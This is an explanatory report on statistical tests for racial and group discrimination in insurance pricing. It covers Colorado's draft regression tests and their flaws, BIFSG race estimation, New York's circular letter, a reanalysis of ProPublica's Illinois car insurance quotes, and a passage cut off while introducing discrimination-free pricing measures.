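| Second step | Is the gap at least 5 percentage points? | Is the rate at least 5% above the average for all policies? |

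A "no" at either step ends the testing. Two "yes" answers lead to a follow-up test of the individual variables.

Insurers may control for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use in both regressions. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Insurance Pricing*, interpret the first step as a test of conditional demographic parity, which requires equal results across groups among people with the same accepted risk factors. They interpret the second step as a tolerance around that requirement. An insurer that uses none of the optional controls is testing plain demographic parity.

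Suppose an insurer approves 92% of 4,000 White applicants and 86% of 1,000 Black applicants, and the groups don't differ on the controls. Logistic regression compares the odds of approval, which are 92 to 8 (11.5) for White applicants and 86 to 14 (6.1) for Black applicants. The ratio of Black to White odds is 0.53. The coefficient is the natural logarithm of that ratio, −0.63, and its p-value is far below 0.05.

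In the second step, the insurer must convert the coefficient to percentage points. The draft uses the marginal effect, the difference in the predicted chance of approval. Here it is 6 points, enough to trigger the follow-up test. But the same coefficient can produce very different gaps. Multiplying the odds by 0.53 lowers a 99% chance of approval to 98%, and a 60% chance to 44%. An insurer can therefore pass even if Black applicants have only about half the odds of approval, as long as nearly all applicants are almost certain to be approved.

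The premium test needs no conversion. A $500,000 policy that costs $1,000 a year has a rate of $2.00 per $1,000 of cover. Suppose 4,000 White customers pay $2.00 on average and 1,000 Black customers pay $2.12, again with no differences on the controls. The coefficient is the gap itself, 12 cents. If it is significant, the insurer turns to the 5% limit, which is open to two readings:

- The gap is 12 cents, which is 5.9% of the overall average of $2.024.
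- The Black customers' rate of $2.12 is 4.7% above the overall average.

Huang and Hooker use the first reading, under which this insurer needs further testing. The draft's wording better fits the second, under which the insurer passes. The second reading is also more lenient when the group is large, because the group's own premiums raise the average. A group that makes up half of the customers would have to pay about 10.5% more than everyone else to be 5% above the average. The draft doesn't specify whether to adjust the group's rate for the controls before making this comparison.

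### Five points and 5%

The approval test uses an absolute tolerance of five percentage points, while the premium test uses a relative tolerance of 5%. An insurer that approves 98% of White applicants and 94% of Black applicants passes the approval test, because the gap is 4 points, although it refuses Black applicants three times as often as White applicants. A relative tolerance of 5% on refusals would allow a gap of only 0.1 points.

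The absolute tolerance does have one advantage, since the gap is 4 points for both approvals and refusals, whereas the ratio is 0.96 for approvals and 3 for refusals. Guidance for life insurers in Singapore nevertheless suggests a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, according to the reinsurer PartnerRe's *When Testing Life Insurance Models, What's Fair About Fairness Metrics and Methods?* (2026).

For premiums, a relative tolerance makes sense because prices differ so much between products. An extra 10 cents per $1,000 of cover is 5% of a $2 rate but only 0.5% of a $20 rate. However, the draft uses one average premium and estimates one dollar gap across all policies. Suppose half of each group buys term cover, which lasts a fixed number of years, and the other half buys permanent cover. White customers pay $1 for term and $9 for permanent cover, while Black customers pay $1.40 and $9. The average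 gap is 20 cents, about 4% of the overall average, so the insurer passes while charging Black term customers 40% more. Controlling for policy type wouldn't reveal this, because the regression would still estimate a single gap, so the insurer would have to test each type separately.

### What an average premium hides

Refusing high-risk applicants lowers their group's average premium, as in the earlier example of an insurer with a cut-off, and can hide a surcharge. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, 80 low-risk and 20 high-risk. The insurer covers every White applicant and charges $2 for a low risk and $6 for a high risk, an average of $2.80. It refuses four of the high-risk Black applicants and charges the other 96 Black applicants 5% more than White customers with the same risk, which is $2.10 or $6.30. Their average premium is also $2.80.

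The approval gap is 4 points and the premium gap is zero, so the insurer passes both tests regardless of how many customers it has. The controls would reveal the surcharge only if they separated high-risk customers from low-risk ones, which they can't do if the difference between them is medical.

A few very high rates can also leave the average almost unchanged. Suppose all 4,000 White customers and 990 of 1,000 Black customers pay $2.00, and the other ten Black customers pay $11.00. The Black average is $2.09, which is within the tolerance on either reading. But those ten people pay $5,500 a year for a $500,000 policy instead of $1,000. The largest-difference form of the Wasserstein distance would be $9.

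### Estimating race from names and addresses

Insurers usually don't know their applicants' race. The draft requires them to estimate it with Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), which combines three clues. For each race, it multiplies:

P(race given surname) × P(first name given race) × P(area given race)

It then scales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are White and 40% are Black, ignoring other groups. The applicant's first name is twice as common among Black people as among White people, and the applicant's area is home to three times as large a share of all Black people as of all White people. The products are in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4 × 2 × 3, or 0.6 to 2.4, so the applicant has an 80% chance of being Black. The method assumes that the three clues are independent within each race, which fails if, for example, relatives with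 the same surname live near one another.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested BIFSG on 1.85 million North Carolina voters whose race was on the electoral register, giving each voter the most probable label. Of the voters labelled Black, 74% had reported being Black. But the method labelled 32% of those who had reported being Black as White. The researchers then matched each voter to the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same gender and age group in the same postal area:

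| How they measured race | Black customers' extra monthly premium |
|---|---|
| Reported race | $2.66 |
| Estimated race, effect of mislabelling alone | $1.71 |
| Estimated race, actual premiums | $3.42 |

The middle row replaces each premium with the average for the voter's reported race. Mislabelling then shrinks the gap by about a third, because each labelled group contains members of the other. With actual premiums, the estimated gap is larger than the true one, because the errors are not random. BIFSG tends to give people the label of the largest group in their area, and premiums also depend on the area. With controls for age and gender, the estimated gap is still too large, at $3.26 instead of $2.55.

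Errors of this size would turn a true gap of 4% into 5.2%, which is over Colorado's limit. Mislabelling alone would turn a true gap of 6% into 3.9%, which is under the limit. A life insurer can't tell whether its own error overstates or understates the gap unless it knows the reported race of at least some customers. Xin and colleagues therefore recommend treating such tests as diagnostic, and suggest that trusted third parties could hold race data so that insurers never see it.

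Insurers could also get different results from the same customers. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) told the division in October that results may depend on which census an insurer uses and on how it assigns people to groups. For example, the draft doesn't specify whether an applicant with an 80% chance of being Black should count fully as a Black applicant or with a weight of 0.8.

### Comparing coefficients with and without race

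An insurer that exceeds a tolerance has to find the variables responsible:

1. Run the regression with all the traditional and external variables, but without race.
2. Run it again with estimated race added.
3. Compare each external variable's coefficient in the two regressions.

If a coefficient differs, the draft treats the variable and any model that uses it as unfairly discriminatory, and the insurer must fix the problem.

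This comparison has a sound statistical basis. Suppose half of an insurer's customers are Black, and 60% of Black customers and 30% of White customers rent their homes. Renting raises the expected cost of claims by 10 cents per $1,000 of cover. Being Black raises it by 20 cents, for reasons the insurer hasn't measured, such as worse access to medical care. Two-thirds of renters are Black, compared with 36% of owners, a difference of 30 points. A cost model without race will therefore give renting a coefficient of:

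10 cents + (20 cents × 0.30) = 16 cents

Adding race lowers the coefficient to 10 cents. It was 6 cents higher without race because renting stood in for race, an error called omitted-variable bias. Huang and Hooker note that the Federal Trade Commission used the same reasoning in 2007 to study credit-based scores in car insurance.

The commission modelled the cost of claims, while Colorado's draft uses the premium. Suppose the insurer in the example charges every renter 16 cents more. In a regression on premiums, the coefficient for renting is 16 cents with or without race in the model, because Black and White renters pay the same surcharge. The variable passes the test, although more than a third of the surcharge comes from race.

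No coefficient can change if the regression contains every variable in the insurer's price formula in the right form. A change indicates that the regression fits the formula badly, for instance because it uses a straight line for rates that rise steeply with age. The draft's version can therefore miss a real proxy and flag a harmless variable.

Using claims instead would be hard in life insurance because a death may come decades after the sale. *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026) explains that the price typically does not correspond to the expected value of any single outcome.

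### The actuaries' objections and the case for the draft

The American Academy of Actuaries supported Colorado's aim but criticised its methods. One objection was that p-values depend on sample size. With 400 White and 100 Black applicants, the approval rates of 92% and 86% give a p-value of about 0.07, so the insurer would pass at the first step despite the 6-point gap. In a July 2024 letter, the Academy (American Academy of Actuaries, 2024) doubted that Colorado has enough life insurance applications to give significant results. The draft appears to add each year's data to that of earlier years, so the sample would grow, but slowly.

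The opposite worry, that a large insurer would fail over a trivial gap, is less serious because the second step excuses any gap below the tolerance. Huang and Hooker propose solving both problems with an equivalence test, in which the insurer has to show that its gap is within the tolerance.

The academy also objected that coefficients often change when an analyst adds a variable to a regression. In logistic regression, this can happen even if race is unrelated to the variable under test. Suppose an external characteristic is equally common in two racial groups of equal size, and it raises the approval rate from 50% to 80% in one group and from 90% to 97% in the other. The odds of approval rise by a factor of about 4 in each group. In the combined data, approval rises from 70% to 89%, and the odds rise by a factor of only 3.3. Adding race to the regression therefore changes the characteristic's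 coefficient.

The draft sets no minimum for the change, so even a change in the sixth decimal place would count as unfair discrimination. Huang and Hooker propose flagging a variable only if the change clearly exceeds a minimum fixed in advance, such as 5% of the coefficient. That would remove trivial failures, but the test would still measure premiums instead of claims.

The academy's third objection was that the controls omit health history, which life insurers have always used. If the Black customers who pay 12 cents more have higher blood pressure on average, and the insurer charges everyone the same for high blood pressure, differences in health may explain the entire gap. PartnerRe illustrates the difficulty with simulated data, in which yes/no measures gave similar results for a score that predicted the outcome within each group and one that only tracked group membership.

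Whether to add health to the controls depends partly on what the test is for. In *Fairness Metrics for Life Insurance*, a report for the Society of Actuaries, Krafcheck, Balnozan and Huang (2026) distinguish individual fairness, which matches premiums to risk, from group fairness, which seeks parity between groups. They say achieving both is usually impossible, and they don't endorse any metric. Adding health would move Colorado's test towards individual fairness.

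The division could defend the first two tests as only a screen, with medical information included in the follow-up. A screen with few controls catches more problems but also raises some false alarms. This defence would be good if the follow-up were reliable, but at present almost any variable sent to the follow-up could fail it.

The academy also considers policy type, one of the permitted controls, too broad. "Permanent" insurance includes whole life policies, which have guarantees, and universal life policies, which don't, and their rates differ. If one group buys the more expensive type more often, a premium gap appears even though the insurer charges everyone the same price for the same product.

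By September 2024, the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) had concluded that premiums are "generally not a good outcome to test" because they depend on many factors outside the models. Those factors are a good reason not to attribute every premium gap to a model, but a regulator who tested only approvals would miss customers whom an insurer accepts and then overcharges.

The academy was commenting on an alternative from the American Council of Life Insurers, the industry's trade association. Huang and Hooker describe it as a test of sufficiency with controls. The insurer regresses an actual outcome on the model's output, first without race and then with it, and passes if the output's coefficient is significant and stays about the same. This lets an insurer defend a gap between groups that reflects real differences in risk. However, the coefficient can stay the same even when the model overstates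 one group's costs relative to another's. For example, if Black customers cost $20 less than White customers at every score, and both groups have the same distribution of scores, adding race doesn't change the coefficient.

Colorado's draft specifies what insurers should calculate for each decision and how large a gap needs investigation. Its main steps are easy to repeat. Most of its defects could be fixed easily by testing each product separately, checking the highest premiums, and setting a minimum change in the coefficients, but its reliance on estimated race is harder to correct.

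### New York's list of measures

New York gave insurers more freedom. Its Department of Financial Services adopted Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 in July 2024. Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance* that an insurer must first check whether outside data or AI has a disproportionate adverse effect on "similarly situated" customers. If so, the insurer must have a legitimate reason and look for a less discriminatory method. The letter encourages insurers to use several statistical measures but sets no thresholds and endorses no method of estimating race.

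The January 2024 draft, which the department adopted with few changes, named six kinds of measure, according to Mondaq's *New York State Department of Financial Services Issues Proposed Artificial Intelligence Circular*. Some apply only to decisions:

| Measure | What it shows | Does it suit a premium? |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse impact ratio | Ratio of the groups' rates of favourable results | Only if someone defines a favourable price |
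| Denials odds ratio | Ratio of the groups' odds of refusal | No |
| Marginal effects | How a change in a variable affects the chance of a bad result | Yes, if measured in dollars |
| Standardised mean difference | Gap in averages, divided by the standard deviation | Yes |
| z-tests and t-tests | Whether chance could explain a gap | Yes, but they don't show its size |
| Drivers of disparity | Which variables cause a gap | Yes, with a suitable method |

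An insurer could apply the adverse impact ratio to premiums by counting everyone in its cheapest price class as favoured, but this brings back a cut-off and ignores how much the others pay.

The standardised mean difference uses every premium, but it depends on how much prices vary. A gap of 12 cents is 0.30 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 40 cents, and 0.05 if it is $2.40. An insurer that sells both cheap and expensive products can therefore report a small figure for a gap that matters to its customers. For premiums, the dollar or percentage gap among customers with similar policies and risks is easier to interpret.

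Huang and Hooker note that the department doesn't say whether to calculate the measures before or after controlling for risk. The phrase "similarly situated" suggests after, but insurers still have to choose the controls.

### Where the Colorado rule stands

Colorado adopted rules on how life insurers govern their use of outside data in 2023, and extended them to car and health insurers in August 2025. *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, noted that the division had not updated the draft tests since September 2023, and that it was unclear whether the division still intended to require BIFSG.

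The governance rules require insurers to describe their testing in an annual report, but there is no official test to describe. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) waived this requirement for the reports due from life insurers in December 2024 and December 2025, but not for later ones. The division dropped that time limit when it reissued the bulletin on 10 June 2026. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the waiver now covers life, car and health insurers, and lasts until the division adopts a testing rule for each type of insurance.

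Connecticut has since made its own proposal. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 4 December 2026) reported that insurers there would also need a way to halt unauthorised actions by AI.

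## Car insurance quotes in Illinois: testing price gaps at equal risk

In April 2017 ProPublica and Consumer Reports published a study of car insurance prices in four American states. The gaps were widest in Illinois, where nearly every insurer charged more in mostly minority zip codes than in white ones with similar claims. Auditors have since used the Illinois quotes as test data. In May 2026 two statisticians used them to check when a price gap exceeds a tolerance, and whether the usual way of calculating such tests is sound. In these data, a high premium is unfavourable to the driver.

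### One driver in 923 zip codes

The reporters bought quotes from a data company and kept the driver the same everywhere. She is a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents, who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry about 13,000 miles a year. The premium covers liability, meaning injury and damage that she causes to others. For risk, ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* uses figures from the state's insurance regulator:

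average loss = liability claims paid in a zip code ÷ cars insured there

The Illinois figures combine all insurers and cover 2012 to 2014. A zip code counts as minority if more than half of its residents are not white. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, analyse 31,382 of the quotes, one from each of 34 insurers in each of 923 zip codes:

| | Minority zip codes | Other zip codes | Difference |
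|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 104 | 819 | |
| Mean annual premium | $482 | $356 | 35.5% |
| Mean annual loss per car | $179 | $161 | 11.6% |

If premiums rose in proportion to losses, the higher losses would justify 11.6% higher premiums. Even after that adjustment, drivers in minority zip codes would be paying about 21% more per dollar of measured loss.

In some individual comparisons, the area with lower risk got the higher quote. According to ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas*, insurers paid out $172 per car in a mostly minority Chicago zip code and $216 in a largely white one, but Geico Casualty quoted the standard driver $409 in the first and $338 in the second.

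To compare whole groups, the reporters fitted one curve of premium against average loss for minority zip codes and another for the rest. They then divided the first curve's average prediction by the second's, using only zip codes with losses above $200. The ratio was above 1.10 for 33 of the 34 insurers.

### The industry's objection

In *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible*, Lynch (2017) objected that the study compares the claims of all drivers in a zip code with the premium of one. Lynch was chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry group. In his example, high-mileage drivers cost an insurer $200 a year and low-mileage drivers cost $100, wherever they live. Everyone in one zip code has high mileage, and everyone in a minority zip code has low mileage. An insurer that charges by mileage alone quotes a high-mileage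 driver $200 in both. But the average loss is $200 in the first zip code and $100 in the second, so the quote looks twice as high relative to risk in the minority zip code.

ProPublica and Consumer Reports replied that they had repeated the analysis for more than 40 driver profiles with consistent results, as reported in Insurance Journal's *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite ‘Errors’ in Industry Criticism* (2017). That doesn't answer Lynch's objection, because each profile still describes the same person in every zip code, while the average loss depends on who lives in the zip code.

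The objection explains the Illinois gap only if minority zip codes have safer drivers on average, so that their roads are more dangerous than their claims suggest. Some evidence from Missouri suggests the opposite. Insurers there classed 38% of cars in zip codes with over 80% minority residents as higher-risk business, compared with 25% in zip codes with under 20% (Missouri Department of Insurance, *Private Passenger Automobile Insurance*, 2018). If Illinois is similar, a safe driver should pay less in a minority zip code than in a white one with the same average loss, and the study understates the gap. This evidence isn't conclusive, though, because insurers' classes may leave out mileage.

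The same Missouri report said ProPublica "got the analysis entirely wrong". Its main evidence was the loss ratio, or claims divided by premiums. A low ratio means customers get little back for what they pay. The ratio was 62.5% in zip codes with the fewest minority residents and 70.1% in those with the most, which suggests minority areas were, if anything, undercharged. *Rating Automobile Insurance* (Lynch, 2021) gives trade association figures for Illinois. In Chicago, the ratio was 55.0% in minority neighbourhoods and 53.8% in others. In the rest of the state, it was 57.2% in minority neighbourhoods and 58.5% in others, so minority neighbourhoods there paid about 2% more per dollar of claims.

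These figures are the best evidence against the view that insurers overcharge minority areas as a whole. They are compatible with the quotes because a loss ratio combines all customers. If careful drivers in an area pay too much and riskier drivers pay too little, the area's loss ratio can look normal.

Fixed costs also complicate the comparison of loss ratios. Suppose each policy costs $100 to run, and two areas have losses of $120 and $290 per car. Premiums that exactly cover losses and running costs are $220 and $390, so the loss ratios are 55% and 74%. Fairly priced high-risk areas should therefore have higher loss ratios, and equal ratios can mean that those areas are overcharged. Missouri's figures fit this pattern, with a loss ratio of 48.7% in the cheapest tenth of territories and 65.9% in the most expensive.

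California's regulator and others also objected that one insurer's losses may differ from the average for all insurers. ProPublica could check this only for Nationwide, which had disclosed its own losses in California. The gap for its subsidiary Allied was 21% using Nationwide's losses and 14% using statewide losses. One insurer in another state is weak evidence, but insurers do not publish the data needed for a better check.

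### Conditional demographic parity for a price

Huang and Hooker test for conditional demographic parity, the standard they see behind Colorado's first step. Strictly, it requires the whole distribution of prices to match across groups among people with the same accepted risk factors, but in practice auditors compare averages. If P is the premium and X the accepted risk factors, the two usual measures are:

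mean difference = E[P given X, minority] − E[P given X, other]

ratio = E[P given X, minority] ÷ E[P given X, other]

Parity means a difference of 0 or a ratio of 1.

They estimate the ratio with a separate regression for each insurer:

log(premium) = μ + β × minority + γ × log(average loss) + ψ × Chicago + r

"Minority" is 1 for minority zip codes and 0 for others, "Chicago" is 1 for zip codes in Chicago and 0 for others, and r is the residual, the part of the log premium that the regression doesn't explain. The estimated ratio is e^β. For State Farm Mutual, β is 0.222, so the ratio is 1.25, which means the company charges about 25% more in minority zip codes after allowing for average loss and for whether the zip code is in Chicago. At the mean premium of $370 across all insurers, the difference is $92 a year.

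Logarithms suit insurance prices because insurers usually multiply a base rate by a series of factors. But a regression on logarithms compares geometric averages, which give less weight to very high prices. Suppose two minority drivers pay $200 and $800, and two white drivers pay $500 each. Both pairs average $500, but their geometric averages are $400 and $500, so the regression would give a ratio of 0.8, as if the minority drivers paid 20% less. An auditor who cares about the $800 premium should also look at the dollar figures.

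### Standard errors for a quote that never varies

The estimate of β needs a standard error to show how precise it is. The ordinary formula is:

σ² × (X′X)⁻¹

X is the table of zip code characteristics, and σ² is the average squared residual. The formula treats residuals as random noise with the same spread everywhere. That can be reasonable for claims, since two similar drivers may have different luck, but it makes little sense for quotes, because the same version of an insurer's pricing formula always gives the same profile the same quote. The residual for a quote is the part of the pricing formula that the simple regression omits, such as territory factors, and it may be much larger in some kinds of zip code than in others. The remaining uncertainty is about which zip codes are in the sample.

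The sandwich estimator replaces the single σ² with each zip code's own squared residual:

(X′X)⁻¹ × (Σ xᵢxᵢ′rᵢ²) × (X′X)⁻¹

Huang and Hooker use a version called HC3. It enlarges the residuals of zip codes with unusual characteristics, because these zip codes pull the regression towards themselves and so appear to fit better than they do.

A simplified comparison without the other controls shows why the correction can raise or lower the standard error. Suppose residuals are typically 0.2 in the 104 minority zip codes and 0.1 in the other 819. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of 0.012 because it uses an average dominated by the larger group. The true standard error is 0.020, or 1.65 times as large, because it depends mainly on the smaller, more variable group. If the two spreads are reversed, the ordinary formula gives 0.020 and the true figure is 0.012.

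In the Illinois data, the ratio of corrected to ordinary errors ranged from 0.685 for Trumbull to 1.775 for Economy Preferred, and it differed from 1 by more than 0.15 for 14 insurers. An auditor therefore can't rely on adding a standard margin to the ordinary error. In this case, all the price gaps were large enough to be significant with either error, so the correction didn't change any conclusions about them.

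Both formulas also treat zip codes as independent draws. But insurers set rates by territory, so neighbouring zip codes often share factors. Thirty zip codes in one territory provide much less information than thirty unrelated ones, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than either formula gives.

### Equivalence tests and their three verdicts

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no gap, and an insurer passes unless the data contradict this. The result therefore depends heavily on sample size. An equivalence test assumes instead that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, and the insurer passes only if the data rule that out.

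In practice, the auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap and compares it with a tolerance fixed in advance. (The 90% interval corresponds to two tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the tolerance.) With a tolerance of 5% in either direction, the results could be:

| Interval for the price gap | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 4% | Significant gap | Pass |
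| 7% to 11% | Significant gap | Fail |
| 2% to 9% | Significant gap | Insufficient information |
| −3% to 9% | No significant gap | Insufficient information |

The last row is the most useful change. Under the ordinary test, this insurer would pass although its gap could be 9%.

The drawback is that a fair insurer may be unable to prove that it is fair. In their paper for actuaries, Huang and Hooker recommend using a failed test to guide further investigation, and say that an audit with direct regulatory consequences needs an adequate sample. Such a sample is hard to get in a study like this one because, although an auditor can request quotes for more drivers, Illinois has a limited number of minority zip codes.

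### The tolerance decides half of the verdicts

All 34 insurers failed Huang and Hooker's test. The estimated gaps ran from $34 a year for Garrison, a subsidiary of USAA, to $158 for Metropolitan Property and Casualty.

To pass, an insurer had to meet two conditions. Its gap had to be within $18.51, which is 5% of the mean premium and follows Colorado's draft for life insurance. Its price ratio also had to be between 0.80 and 1.25, a band borrowed from the four-fifths rule. The second condition is redundant, because any insurer within 5% is also within the wider band. Applied separately, the two tolerances give very different results:

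| Insurer | Price ratio | 90% interval | 5% tolerance | Four-fifths band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrison | 1.09 | 1.08 to 1.11 | Fail | Pass |
| State Farm Mutual | 1.25 | 1.23 to 1.27 | Fail | Insufficient information |
| Metropolitan Property and Casualty | 1.43 | 1.37 to 1.49 | Fail | Fail |

Under the four-fifths band alone, 17 of the 34 insurers would pass, 9 would fail and 8 would have intervals that straddle the limit. Huang and Hooker's full results contradict their statement that no interval comes near the limit.

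The four-fifths band is a poor choice for prices, because it was chosen for hiring rates and there is no obvious reason it should suit premiums. Illinois drivers must buy liability cover, and under the band, an insurer could charge every driver in a minority zip code up to 25% more, about $92 a year at the mean premium. The 5% tolerance is easier to defend, although it is also a convention. Huang and Hooker suggest that future work should base tolerances on what the excess premiums cost consumers.

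### Correcting the proxy test

Colorado's draft also includes a test that compares a variable's coefficient in regressions with and without race. Huang and Hooker applied this test to average loss, the only variable in the data that could be tested, using the minority indicator instead of race. They flagged an insurer if the change in the coefficient was statistically significant and more than 10% of its original value.

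The usual formula for the uncertainty of the shift adds the variances of the two coefficients, as if they came from separate data. But both regressions use the same premiums, so their errors largely cancel, much as a faulty scale can still measure how much weight someone has gained. The correct calculation subtracts the overlap:

variance of the shift = variance of the first + variance of the second − 2 × their covariance

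The corrected standard errors were 92% smaller on average. For Farmers Automobile, the coefficient shifted by 22.2%. Dividing that shift by its standard error gave 1.07 under the usual formula and 12.59 after the correction. The test required at least 1.645.

Under the usual formula, no insurer had a significant shift. After the correction, all 34 did, and the 16 that also passed the 10% threshold were flagged. (The paper says 17 in places, but its list and table both show 16.) The threshold matters as much here as the tolerance did for the price gaps, because all 34 shifts exceed the 5% minimum suggested in the version for actuaries. The smallest is 6.6%.

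### Does a coefficient shift show proxy discrimination?

The arithmetic of omitted variables gives a simple expression for the shift:

shift = β × the slope of minority status on average loss

The slope describes how much more likely a zip code is to be mostly minority as its average loss rises, after controlling for Chicago. It depends only on the zip codes, which are the same for every insurer. The published results imply a slope of about 0.092 for each insurer, so the shift is the price gap multiplied by a constant. If the slope is treated as fixed, the shift is significant whenever the price gap is, so testing the shift adds no information about an insurer beyond the test of its price gap.

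This also suggests that the corrected standard errors are probably too small for some insurers. For Farmers Automobile, the price gap is about 7 times its standard error, while the shift is nearly 13 times its standard error. A fixed fraction of a gap shouldn't be estimated more precisely, relative to its size, than the gap itself. The usual formula is still wrong because it ignores the overlap.

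The 10% threshold does add something, because it compares the shift with how strongly the premium follows average loss. The results can be surprising:

| Insurer | Annual price gap | Premium increase when losses are 10% higher | Relative shift | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAA Casualty | $35 | 0.7% | 11.5% | Yes |
| State Farm Mutual | $92 | 2.7% | 7.4% | No |
| Farmers Automobile | $127 | 1.2% | 22.2% | Yes |

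The third column is calculated from the published shifts. USAA Casualty has one of the smallest price gaps, but its premiums hardly follow average loss, so a small shift is large in relative terms. State Farm's gap is more than twice as large, but it is not flagged because its premiums follow losses more closely.

A more basic problem is that average loss is the regulator's figure for all insurers combined, and nothing in the data shows that any insurer uses it to set prices. A shift in its coefficient can't show that a rating factor such as credit history or occupation stands in for race. The coefficient could also shift if insurers charge for a real risk, such as heavy traffic, that average loss measures badly and that is more common in minority zip codes. The 16 flags are therefore a reason to examine those insurers' rating factors, not evidence of proxy discrimination. A direct test would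 have to start from the price and measure how much of it comes from a permitted variable standing in for race.

Huang stresses in UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework* that the example shows how the correction changes an audit's results and does not support conclusions about any individual insurer.

### What the data leave out

Because the quotes are for zip codes rather than individual drivers, they can't show whether a Black driver and a white driver in the same zip code pay different amounts. The analysis also treats a zip code that is 51% minority the same as one that is 99% minority, and counts each zip code equally, however few drivers it has.

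The standard driver has excellent credit. ProPublica's other profiles varied age, gender and the number of drivers and cars, so they don't show whether the gap is wider for people with poor credit, whom many insurers charge more.

With only two controls, the regressions explain 44% of the variation in log premiums on average, and some of the rest may reflect legitimate risk factors. The losses are also several years older than the 2017 premiums, and three years of claims are a noisy measure in a small zip code, where one serious injury can make up most of the total. This noise weakens the estimated link between losses and premiums, so the regression adjusts too little for the higher losses in minority zip codes and overstates the gap. But even the full proportional adjustment earlier left premiums 21% higher on average, so noise alone is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

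A single statewide gap can also mislead. Since 1972, Illinois has required each insurer to charge one rate for bodily injury cover throughout Chicago, though rates for property damage can vary. When ProPublica analysed Chicago separately, only 8 of the 34 insurers had ratios above 1.10. State Farm Mutual's ratio was 1.19 for Illinois but 0.995 within the city. Huang and Hooker's regression allows Chicago to have a different price level, but assumes the same racial gap inside and outside the city. An investigator would need to estimate the two gaps separately.

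Newer evidence shows that location still has a large effect on Illinois premiums. *Auto Insurance Rates* (2026), by the algorithm auditing firm ORCAA, compares the factors insurers filed for a zip code in Harvey, where 94% of residents are not white, with those for one in Warsaw, where 6% are not. On average, the Harvey factor was 2.57 times as high as Warsaw's for bodily injury and 1.67 times as high for property damage. But ORCAA chose zip codes near the two extremes and did not compare their claims, so we can't tell from these figures whether the factors differ by more than the risk does.

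Hancock (2026), in *Pritzker signs bills allowing state to review insurance rate hikes*, reports that a law signed in August gives Illinois's insurance department authority to review and approve changes to car insurance rates. If the department uses these reviews to collect each insurer's own losses by zip code, it could run a better version of the analysis that doesn't rely on the average for all insurers.

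## Insurance premiums and proxy discrimination: a measure made for prices

The Illinois quotes were not enough to determine whether any rating factor acted as a proxy for race. Lindholm, Richman, Tsanakas and Wüthrich, who research insurance mathematics, developed a measure of how much a price depends on inferring a protected attribute from permitted ones. To calculate it, an auditor needs the insurer's claims records and must know which protected group at least some of the customers belong to. As before, high premiums are unfavourable.

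An invented insurer shows why the usual criteria fit premiums unevenly and what the new measure adds. It has equal numbers of customers in town and in the country, and equal numbers from groups a and b. Their expected claims per year are:

| | Group a | Group b | Share of customers in b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | $100 | $140 | 80% |
| Country | $80 | $120 | 20% |

The law forbids the insurer from using group membership to set prices, as European law does with sex. If the insurer charges everyone the average cost for where they live, the premiums are $132 in town and $88 in the country.

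### Independence, separation and sufficiency for a premium

*Measuring and Mitigating Biases in Motor Insurance Pricing* (Moriah, Vermet and Charpentier, 2023) gives each of the three criteria a strong form, which compares whole distributions, and a weak form, which compares averages.

The weak form of independence requires the same average premium in both groups. It is easy to check, but it conflicts with charging for risk. Members of a cost $84 on average and members of b cost $136, so if everyone paid $110, members of a would pay on average $26 more than they cost and members of b $26 less.

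The result also depends on the insurer's mix of customers. At premiums of $132 and $88, members of b pay $26.40 more on average because most of them live in town. Another insurer could charge the same premiums and have no gap if the same share of each group lived in town. In *What is fair?*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024) find this hard to explain and accept.

Separation compares people with the same actual claims. In the Québec car insurance records that Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2026), in *A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates*, analyse, about 97% show no claim. Conditioning on an outcome this rare changes almost nothing. Suppose every claim in the example costs $2,000 and nobody has more than one a year, so that an expected cost of $100 means a 5% chance of a claim. The gap in average premiums is then:

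| Customers compared | Gap, b minus a |
|---|---|
| Everyone | $26.40 |
| No claim this year | $26.40 |
| One claim this year | $25.76 |

Because a year's claims depend so much on luck, the separation test in practice gives the same result as the independence test. It can even be impossible to pass, as in Lindholm and colleagues' example of claims that only one sex makes and only within a certain age range. The person's age, and therefore the premium, can then be inferred from the claim and the sex together.

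The strong form of sufficiency fails if people who pay the same premium have the same average claims in each group, but one group's claims vary more. The weak form requires only that premiums match expected cost in each group, which is close to what actuaries check when they compare loss ratios.

The premium of $132 fails even the weak form, because group a's members in town cost $100 and group b's cost $140. In this example, the insurer can pass only by charging the groups different prices, which the law forbids. The conflict disappears if group membership adds no information about cost beyond what the permitted factors already provide. Lindholm and colleagues suggest that detailed driving data might meet this condition for sex in car insurance.

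### Three ways to set the price

Lindholm and colleagues compare three prices. Let Y be the claims cost, x the permitted factors and d the group:

- **Best-estimate price:** μ(x, d) = E[Y given x and d]
- **Price without the group:** μ(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d given x)
- **Discrimination-free price:** μ*(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × w(d)

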